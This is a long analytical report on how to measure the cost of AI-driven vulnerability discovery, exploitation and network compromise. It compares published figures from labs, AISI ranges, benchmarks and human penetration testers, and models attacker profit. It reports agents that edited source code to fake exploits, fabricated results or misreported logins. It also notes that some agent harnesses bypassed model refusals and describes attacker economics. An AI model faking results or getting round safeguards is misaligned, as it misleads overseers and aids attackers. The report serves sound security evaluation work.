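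Anthropic spent about ten times as much on the same library. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that several hundred runs costing about $10,000 found several important flaws and many others. It gives no total, so nobody can calculate a cost per flaw, and the comparison does not show that depthfirst's agent is ten times cheaper. One of the flaws Anthropic found had gone unnoticed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so it counts towards a cost per confirmed flaw but probably not towards a cost per exploit.

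Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much the cost per finding depends on which runs and findings are counted. A thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they say this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. If there were about 40 findings, the average cost was about $500 each. An attacker who wanted a flaw as serious as the worst one would have paid for all thousand runs.

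Another thousand runs would probably be worse value. Anthropic had the model rank each program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and started with the most promising. Because each run looked at a different file, a constant success rate per run is a poor assumption.

A separate Anthropic test gives no prices, but it shows how much harder it is to take over a program than to crash it. Mythos Preview ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took full control of the program in ten cases. On average, there was one mild crash for about every 12 runs and one takeover for about every 700.

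The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment, although the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. A low cost per flaw found would have revealed little about this increase in ability.

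### Exploits for known flaws in 2026

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits, which each give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000.

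They chose these two examples from more than 20 successes and don't give the cost of the other successes or of the failures. If about half the attempts succeeded and a failure cost as much as a success, the expected cost per exploit would be about twice the cost of a successful attempt. The published exploits also need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off, and would probably fail on a kernel compiled with different settings. An attacker might have to pay again to adapt them.

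Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI security products, reports a far lower cost. From April to June 2026, Quantro's agents tried to exploit 3,029 known flaws and produced working exploits for 2,183 (72%), at a median cost of $2.83. The flaws were mostly in open-source software that Quantro could rebuild in a container, a small isolated environment (Callahan, 2026). Another company, Loginsoft, verified 998 of the results, but it was also a partner in the research and supplied data for it.

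Quantro's median is several hundred times lower than Anthropic's two prices, although all three figures are for exploits of known flaws. A Quantro exploit had to trigger a chosen signal in a vulnerable program, while an Anthropic exploit had to take over a modern operating system with its defences switched on.

Half the successful exploits cost more than the median of $2.83, and the median doesn't show how much more. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents that look for flaws in mobile apps, reports both the median and the total. The median run cost $10.95, but all 500 runs cost $6,973.19, or $13.95 each on average. Multiplying the median by 500 would understate the total by about a fifth.

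The headline figure also omits the cost of the 846 flaws that Quantro's agents failed to exploit, about 0.39 for every success. If the average success cost 27% more than the median, as the average run did in *MobileCybench*, it would cost about $3.60. If each failure cost $10, failures would add about $3.90 per success, raising the expected cost per exploit to about $7.50, more than two and a half times the headline figure. Both assumptions are illustrative. Quantro says it has published data for each flaw, which may let an evaluator replace them with measured values.

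The table compares the main prices. None of them includes the cost of building the agent.

| Source | Target | Published price | What it counted | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 known flaws | $8.80 | Working exploits, with failures included | Checking by hand |
| Help Net Security | WordPress plugins | About $20 | Confirmed new flaws | 30 to 60 minutes of human checking per flaw |
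| Chen and colleagues | JavaScript and Java packages | $0.97 | Alerts; about $12.79 per working exploit | Confirming which exploits used real flaws |
| The Next Web | FFmpeg | About $1,000 in total | 21 new flaws; about $48 each | Staff time |
| Carlini and colleagues | FFmpeg | About $10,000 in total | Several hundred runs | Total number of flaws |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenBSD | Under $20,000 in total | 1,000 runs, with several dozen findings | Human review |
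| Carlini and colleagues | Linux kernel | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | Two selected exploits of known flaws | Failures and the other exploits |
| Quantro Security | 3,029 known flaws | $2.83 (median) | Successful exploits | 846 failures and the size of the largest bills |

### Telling real flaws from false ones

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist or does no harm. The cost of removing false positives depends mainly on whether a computer can recognise the flaw. Memory errors are the easiest case, because the tool AddressSanitizer detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, and every one described a real flaw.

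Logic flaws, such as a way around a login page, have no equivalent test, because the program runs exactly as written. Someone has to know what it was supposed to do. In VulnSage, for example, agents got 672 programs to reach a dangerous operation, but in 489 of those cases they had not exploited a real flaw. For alerts about path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files it should keep private, they had exploited a real flaw in only 7 of 196 cases. Some packages are meant to open any file they are asked for, so getting them to open one does not prove that they have a flaw.

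Agents also fake results. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited a program's source code to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had created. Techstrong TV's *Quantro Security Reframes AI Vulnerability Exploitation* reports that Quantro's models sometimes made up results when they couldn't finish a task. A price based on what agents report can therefore be far too low.

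Quantro used two automatic controls against this. The exploit had to fail against the patched version of the program, since an exploit that still works there is not using the flaw. A harmless input also had to fail to trigger the success signal, since otherwise the signal would not be evidence of an exploit. The first control needs a patch, which doesn't exist for a zero-day, so Cloudflare has the agent propose one with each finding. Cloudflare then runs the agent's test before and after applying the patch, and expects the result to change.

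Cloudflare reported that such checks removed many of its findings. Its agents flagged 20,799 suspected flaws, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and another 1,154 that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for its engineers to fix. Counting the duplicates as separate flaws would have made the cost per flaw look much too low.

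The number of officially published flaws is a poor measure of how many have been confirmed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The other findings may still be real, because reporting a flaw and waiting for a patch takes months, and some findings may never get an entry.

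### When checking costs more than the search

Yu's team spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each WordPress flaw by hand, even after the automatic tests. At the $50 an hour assumed by Fang and colleagues, this work adds $25 to $50 to a model bill of $20. At the $15 an hour that Murray and colleagues assumed for a Russian expert, it adds $7.50 to $15. Checking costs more than the model when wages exceed $40 an hour for a 30-minute check, or $20 an hour for a 60-minute check.

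Checking 300 flaws takes one person 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The search took three days. Yu called human review the main bottleneck.

False reports add to this. The automatic tests removed more than 80% of false positives, but somebody still has to reject the rest. If the agents had produced 1,000 false reports, up to 200 would have reached the team. Rejecting 200 reports at 45 minutes each would take 150 hours, or an extra half hour for every real flaw.

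In the invented scan, spending 45 minutes checking each of the 50 confirmed flaws would cost $1,875 at $50 an hour, more than the $1,750 spent on everything else. That would raise the cost per confirmed flaw from $25 to $62.50 and the cost per exploit from $175 to $362.50.

An attacker may not need this much checking. Yu's team had to be sure of every flaw before reporting it, while a criminal needs only a few that work and can test them on a private copy of the software. A criminal could also try unchecked exploits on real targets, at the risk of setting off alarms. The team's checking time is therefore closer to a high estimate of what an attacker would need. An evaluator should publish this time in hours so that readers can calculate the cost using their own wage.

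Models may take over some of the work of reviewing reports. Anthropic hired security experts to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Few of those reports can have been worthless, but Anthropic had already filtered its findings before sending the most serious ones to the experts.

### Bug bounties and exploit brokers

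People already buy and sell software flaws, so market prices are an obvious comparison. Software makers pay bug bounties to people who report flaws in their products. Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mainly to governments.

These prices can far exceed the cost of finding a flaw with AI. In July 2026, researchers at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress itself that let anyone run code on a site without logging in. The company's *wp2shell* (2026) puts the compute cost at about $25 and says brokers would pay orders of magnitude more for the exploit. A newsletter from the security vendor Pixee, *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), values it at $500,000, about 20,000 times the compute cost.

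The $25, like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, is the cost of a search that worked. If 99 similar searches had found nothing, the cost per successful search would be $2,500. That is still far below $500,000, so failed searches alone probably don't explain the gap.

A broker's price depends on what the exploit is worth to a buyer and how few people can supply it. The buyer also pays for secrecy, because the exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw. Pixee reports that in this case attackers had their own working exploit 72 hours after WordPress released a patch. If finding such flaws becomes cheap and routine, more sellers should appear and broker prices should fall.

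A completed sale still sets an upper limit on the cost, as Schechter argued, but a broker's advertised offer doesn't until someone accepts it.

A bounty can be lower than the cost of finding the flaw, because usually only the first person to report it gets paid. If ten people each spend $1,000 worth of time looking for the same flaw and one of them collects $5,000, finding it cost $10,000 in total. Bounties are more useful for estimating what a flaw is worth, which is how a benchmark called BountyBench uses them.

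Cost comparisons should also include older software tools. TrendAI says it solved nearly a third of its exploits on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, without AI. It found that conventional methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, were often faster and cheaper. For flaws like these, an attacker can pay less than the price of an AI agent.

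## Measuring the cost of breaking into a network

A single exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker must also find other machines, steal passwords, gain an administrator's permissions and move between parts of the network. An agent can get most of these steps right and still gain nothing useful, so a full attack can cost far more than the combined price of its steps.

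If an attack has $m$ steps and the agent completes each with probability $r$, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability

$$p = r^m$$

In a 32-step attack, an agent that gets each step right 96.3% of the time succeeds in 30% of runs. If it gets each step right 98.4% of the time, it succeeds in 60%, which halves the expected cost per success. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry some of them, but this calculation shows why a small gain in reliability matters so much in a long attack. The cost also depends on where the agent fails, because a run that fails at the last step costs about as much as one that succeeds.

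### Steps, milestones and full compromises

An evaluator can measure the cost of partial progress in two ways. The cost per step is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of steps they completed. The cost per milestone is the expected cost of reaching a stated level of access, such as control of one server. To calculate it, the evaluator adds up the cost of each run until it reached the milestone, or its full cost if it never did, and divides the total by the number of runs that reached the milestone. The cost per full compromise is the cost of the last milestone.

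The table shows an invented example of ten runs at a ten-step attack, with a limit of $100 per run.

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Average spent by then | Spent by the other runs | Cost per milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 9 | $10 | $100 | $21 |
| Control of one server | 6 | $30 | $400 | $97 |
| Full compromise | 2 | $70 | $800 | $470 |

The ten runs cost $940. If they completed 60 steps in total, each step cost an average of $15.67, and ten steps would cost $157. That is a third of the actual cost of a full compromise, because most of the completed steps were in runs that later failed.

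The right unit depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who sells stolen passwords would pay $21 for each, while someone who wants to lock up the whole network would pay $470. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) gives a milestone price for an agent that started inside a network, an average of $17.47 per fully compromised user account. One account is much less than the whole network, but the price also doesn't account for promising leads that the agent had not followed up when a run ended. An attacker who continued from those leads might get the next account for less.

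### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to measure progress through a long attack. The range simulates a small company network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

In a March 2026 paper, Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models on this range and on a second one, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If a model completes 59% more steps with ten times as many tokens, its average cost per step rises about sixfold. An evaluator minimising cost per step would therefore choose short runs, which may never finish the attack.

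Newer models got further with the same budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The original Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

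The cost per step can be a poor guide to the cost of a takeover, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. A 100-million-token run with this model cost AISI about $85, or about $5.30 per step. At that rate, all 32 steps would cost about $170. But Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten runs. By the exact form of the rule for zero successes, a full takeover would cost at least $328, and it could cost many times more.

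The same error is smaller when a model sometimes succeeds. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in its first ten attempts. Three of those attempts completed all 32 steps, for a total of 96, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each. Multiplying the model's cost per step by 32 would give less than half of its cost per full compromise, regardless of how much a run cost.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the cost per success precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably better, especially since it also completed Cooling Tower, but its cost per success on The Last Ones may not have halved.

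### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for the company's offices, its system managers and its researchers. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, and a special workstation for administrators. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

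Each agent started on its own machine with a connection to the network but no password for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal. AISI had not planted a route, so the agents found one by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools.

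| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault isn't evidence about the model. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

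The published $168 is a median, so the expected cost per success could be higher. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. The 95% lower bound is about 78%, calculated the same way as the bound for zero successes. At that rate, a success would cost up to 28% more, reaching about $216 if failures cost as much as successes.

The $168 is a better estimate of what one attack on this range costs than the roughly $50 spent on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attacker can't count on getting a run that fast. Starting 12 copies at once and stopping them all when one got in would cost about $600, because each copy would have spent something like $50 by then.

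### How the test conditions affect the $168

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and throw an intruder out. This lowers the measured cost, and it does so more for slow agents. Suppose a security team would discover the intruder at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and the attacker then had to start again on a similar network. If the agent costs $a$ per hour and needs $t$ hours, the expected cost per success is

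$$E = a\,\frac{e^{\lambda t} - 1}{\lambda}$$

Based on the medians, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $10.90 an hour and GPT-6 Astra about $10.10. If defenders had a 5% chance of discovering an attack each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would go undetected long enough to succeed in 45% of attacks, at a cost of about $256 per success. GPT-6 Astra would do so in only 11% of attacks, at about $1,550 per success. A success with GPT-6 Astra therefore costs six times as much as one with GPT-6.2 Astra when there are defenders, compared with two and a half times as much when there are none.

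The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody measured how often the models would have been noticed. Stealth may be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of the simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94% of them, but the two models did about equally well at evading detection (52% and 51%).

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter ones, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. A long attack gives a safety filter many chances to interfere. If an attack needed 300 turns and the filter had a 1% chance of ending the run at each turn, only about 5% of runs would finish. The expected cost per success would rise from $168 to about $1,100, and the provider might well close the account before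 the attacker succeeded.

Safeguards don't always work, though. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that the agent programs MAPTA and Claude Code refused to attack a real network, while the researchers' own program, ARTEMIS, ran on the same models without any refusals. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to test safeguards with several agent programs before relying on them in a cost estimate. For an attacker who has obtained an unrestricted model, the $168 figure needs no adjustment for safeguards.

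The third condition arose by mistake. A badly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines. In effect, they began with a foothold, although they still had no passwords. The $168 therefore covers the part of the attack after the initial break-in.

To estimate the cost of an attack that starts outside the network, an evaluator has to add the cost of getting a foothold. If each attempt at a foothold costs $100 and half succeed, a foothold costs $200 on average, and the whole attack costs about $368. This assumes the agent always succeeds once inside. If it succeeds only half the time and loses the foothold with each failure, a full compromise takes an average of two footholds and two attempts inside, or about $736. AISI plans to test the two starting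 points separately in the next version of the range, which would replace these invented numbers with measured ones.

Several smaller conditions also made the range easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well with the virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Recovering a password is a narrower goal than stealing or encrypting a company's data.

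The attack was harder because the agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which could have made the attack easier or harder, since the agents had fewer places to get lost but also fewer ways in. AISI thinks better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. For an attacker with an unrestricted model and the same foothold, $168 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for this network. It is probably too low for a similar network with an alert security team.

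### Comparing agents with human testers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, so a tester's pay gives an obvious comparison. If a person is paid $w$ an hour, needs $h$ hours per attempt and succeeds with probability $s$, the human-relative cost of a success is

$$R = \frac{w\,h\,p}{s\,c}$$

where $c$ is the agent's cost per attempt and $p$ is its success rate. The agent is cheaper when $R$ is above 1.

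The table applies the formula to The Last Ones, using AISI's estimate of 20 hours. It assumes that an agent's run costs $100 and that the person always succeeds. Murray and colleagues assumed the $15 wage for a Russian expert. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* gives $53.09 as a penetration tester's average hourly pay and $100 to $300 as the range that testing companies charge.

| Human rate per hour | Human cost | Ratio if the agent succeeds 10% of the time | 30% | 60% |
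|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $300 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| $53.09 | $1,062 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| $300 | $6,000 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

Depending on the wage assumed for a person, the same agent run could be three times as expensive as the person or 36 times cheaper. The hours are uncertain too. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of the shorter tasks it uses to track progress, and warns that other experts could be faster or slower. Its 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and if a good tester needed only 10, every ratio in the table would halve. The relevant wage for a criminal is what the criminal would actually pay, so using an American consultancy's rate overstates the savings from using an agent.

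To match the $168 cost on Zero Energy, a human tester would have to finish in about 11 hours at $15 an hour, a little over 3 hours at $53.09, or 34 minutes at $300. AISI spent five months building the range, and some news coverage compared that with the five-hour run. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a network with breaking into one.

Lin and colleagues tested people and AI agents on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. They hired ten cybersecurity professionals to look for weaknesses, and they also ran ARTEMIS, a system in which one model assigns work to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. The professionals and the agents all had accounts with a student's permissions. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity.

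The study's abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second used several models and cost $59 an hour, nearly the hourly equivalent of the average American tester's salary of $125,034. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh, ahead of five professionals.

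Lin and colleagues ran both versions for 16 hours, for $291 and $944, but scored only the first 10 hours to match the time the professionals had. The table therefore counts 10 hours at each version's hourly rate, since dividing the full 16-hour cost by the scored findings would overstate the cost per finding by 60%. It also counts 10 hours for every professional. The professionals submitted 69 valid findings in total, including duplicates where different people found the same flaw.

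| Tester | Cost per hour | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional at a Russian expert's salary | $15 | 6.9 | $22 |
| Average professional at an American salary | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional at the study's flat fee of $2,000 | $200 | 6.9 | $290 |

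The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about a third as much per finding as an average professional on an American salary, and about a tenth as much as the people the researchers paid. It cost more than a professional on $15 an hour would have. Individual skill also matters. The best professional, with 13 valid findings, would have cost about $46 per finding on an American salary, less than the more expensive version of ARTEMIS.

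These costs leave out the human work involved in running the agents. A member of the research team watched ARTEMIS constantly and could stop it. Paying that person $60 an hour would raise the cheaper version's cost from $18 to $78 an hour, which is more than the professional's salary. A criminal might run ARTEMIS without a supervisor, but would still have to deal with false reports. Five of the cheaper version's 11 submissions were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had actually sent it back to the login page.

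A valid finding is also a smaller achievement than a full compromise, and ARTEMIS and the professionals had different mixes of findings. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS missed this route because it could not use such pages well, but it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load it. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the prices, like those for Zero Energy, leave out the cost of being caught.

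## Comparing the cost of an attack with what it earns

A criminal who attacks for money will pay $168 to break into a network only if the break-in is likely to bring in more than that. An evaluator who wants to judge whether such attacks are likely must therefore estimate income as well as cost. Income is much harder to measure, because test ranges do not contain real money.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal's profit. The attacker pays once to find a flaw and write an exploit, then earns money from each victim. The value of the attack is

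$$V = \pi N - C$$

where $\pi$ is the profit per victim, $N$ is the number of victims and $C$ is the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. The attack breaks even when $V$ is zero, so the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{C}{\pi}$$

victims. If only a share $f$ of a program's users become victims, the program must have at least $C/(f\pi)$ users to be worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who spends even $1,000 at the start has to target at least several thousand users to expect any profit. That fits a case in which 1% of users become victims and each brings in $20. The attacker then earns 20 cents per user on average and needs 5,000 users.

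### Why cheaper discovery matters for rarely used software

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, because fewer people have tested the smaller program. But it does not cost a thousand times less, since the attacker still has to understand the code and build the exploit. The table shows an invented example, again assuming the attacker earns 20 cents per user.

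| | Popular program | Niche program, human search | Niche program, AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the exploit | $500,000 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Income | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | $1,500,000 | –$3,000 | $1,950 |
| Users needed to break even | 2,500,000 | 25,000 | 250 |

A human attacker would ignore the niche program. AI makes attacking it profitable, but the attacker would need about 770 such programs to earn as much as from the popular one. If each flaw cost $20, the figure TrendAI's researcher gave for WordPress plugins, the attacker would break even on a program with 100 users.

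Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. This cost $270, and the model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, but checking 54 reports for half an hour each at $50 an hour would raise it to $540. At 20 cents per user, an extension with under 1,000 users would earn the attacker less than $200, so the attack might be profitable only if the attacker skipped the checking.

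They concluded that such attacks were probably not yet worthwhile. For comparison, they cited an average bounty of $501 for the same kind of flaw at companies with millions of users. Models from early 2025 also could not test their own exploits on these extensions. That obstacle has since become smaller. VulnSage wrote and ran its exploits automatically, at about $16 per new flaw.

Cheaper discovery does not make an attack profitable if getting money out of each victim costs more than the victim yields. In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about $3 of tokens to work through a bank's website and set up a transfer from a logged-in account. If the average victim yielded $2, the attacker would lose $1 per victim even if the exploit were free.

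The model also shows that unreliable agents can be a bigger problem than Carlini and colleagues suggest, because failed exploits reduce an attack's income but not its costs. They argue that if 10% of exploits fail because the AI reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attack loses only 10% of its value. But an attack that would have earned $1,000 at a cost of $900 would then earn $900 and make no profit.

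### Simulated theft from smart contracts

For ordinary software, $\pi$ is mostly guesswork. Smart contracts are an exception because a flaw in one can let an attacker take money directly. They are programs that run on a blockchain and hold or move cryptocurrency without human involvement. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

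The agent gets the contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain, frozen at a chosen point. It has an hour to write a script that exploits the contract. The attempt succeeds if the agent ends with at least 0.1 more of the blockchain's own currency (Ether or BNB) than it started with. The evaluators convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft, and count each model's best result from eight attempts.

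Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated theft. The models' training data may have described some of the real attacks on these contracts, so Xiao and colleagues separately counted the contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million in simulated theft.

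Two of the 19 flaws account for 92% of that sum. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, including $3.5 million from one called FPC. The total therefore depends heavily on which contracts are in the test. When Gizmodo first reported the results, Opus 4.5's total was about $4.5 million, from half of 34 contracts. The $3.7 million figure uses a later cutoff date, which leaves only 20 contracts for that model.

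A few large contracts can also strongly affect growth rates. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the simulated income of the best models doubled every 1.3 months over a year. A model that could exploit every contract except the two largest would have earned at most about $370,000. Exploiting those two as well would multiply its income by 12, which would count as more than three and a half doublings.

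Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few large cases dominate the total, but they still prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about money, not how many flaws they find. Their best example is FPC, which both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited. GPT-5 took only $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took more by also draining many other pools of money with the same weakness. The two results would count equally in a success rate. This is a good reason to report dollars, but the evaluator should also publish the median and the share of the total that came from the largest case.

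The researchers also found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and had almost no relationship to the complexity of its code. An increase in the total stolen may therefore be weak evidence of greater skill. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated version of the test, for a total of $35 million. That is about $2.9 million per contract, compared with $240,000 for the 19 earlier ones. Most of that difference probably comes from the money the contracts held, although Mythos Preview is clearly a stronger model.

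Test conditions matter as much as the choice of contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, in which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining money from flawed contracts on a small, clean test blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models' release. The agents worked on copies of the real blockchains, without hints, and succeeded only if they made a net profit. No agent made a net profit in any of the 110 combinations of agent and theft, although the best agent detected 65% of the flaws.

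Mythos Preview's perfect score came less than three months later. The SCONE-bench result reflects eight attempts at each contract as well as the stronger model. The original version of that benchmark also gave the agent a list of what each contract held and a tool for finding the most profitable way to trade stolen tokens. Including the tool is reasonable because an attacker could build one once and reuse it, but its cost should count as a fixed cost.

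### Scanning 2,849 live contracts

The $4.6 million is income, not profit. Xiao and colleagues point out that they cannot calculate profit from the benchmark, because every contract in it is known to have a flaw, whereas a real attacker would have to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept 2,849 that had published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. GPT-5 examined each one once, again in simulation.

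| | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Model usage | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

GPT-5 found two flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards paid them out each time someone called it. In the other contract, anyone could claim trading fees if the owner had not named a recipient.

Xiao and colleagues present the result as proof that profitable autonomous attacks are technically feasible. The simulated income exceeded the cost of tokens, but two flaws are far too few to establish that such a scan makes money on average. A count of two has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 7.2, so the expected cost per flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. If each flaw is worth $1,847, the average scan could make anything from a loss of about $3,000 to a profit of nearly $10,000.

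Even if the true average is two flaws, an attacker who scanned a similar set of contracts would find none 14% of the time and only one 27% of the time, and would probably lose money in either case.

The income is just as uncertain. The rewards flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test, but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take. That would have raised the profit from the whole scan from $218 to more than $16,000. The costs also leave out staff pay. At $15 an hour, 15 hours of work would use up the $218, and building the agent surely took longer.

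Xiao and colleagues reply that their cost is a rough upper bound, because they spent most of the money on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker could use better filters to skip many of those contracts. If a filter removed half the contracts and kept both flawed ones, the profit would rise from $218 to $1,956. They also expect each scan to become cheaper as models need fewer tokens.

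The scan suggests that attackers still need to choose targets well even when an attempt costs only a few dollars. Examining a contract cost $1.22 on average, and at that price examining all 9.4 million contracts would have cost about $11.5 million. More attempts increase profit only if the average attempt earns more than it costs, which depends on the choice of targets. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that, at a few dollars per attempt, attackers have to decide how many attempts they can afford rather than which targets to choose.

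### Valuing success by bug bounties

Most software doesn't hold money that an agent can take in a simulation. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, instead use what companies paid people for reporting flaws. Their benchmark contains 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws, with awards from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

- In Detect, the agent must find a flaw without being told what to look for and write an exploit for it. The exploit normally has to work on the current version of the software and fail on a version with the flaw repaired.
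- In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and must write a working exploit.
- In Patch, the agent gets a description and must repair the flaw without breaking the software.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. They included two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the researchers built the other agents.

| Agent | Detect | Value | Exploit | Patch | Value |
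|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | $1,350 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | 47.5% | 90.0% | $14,152 |
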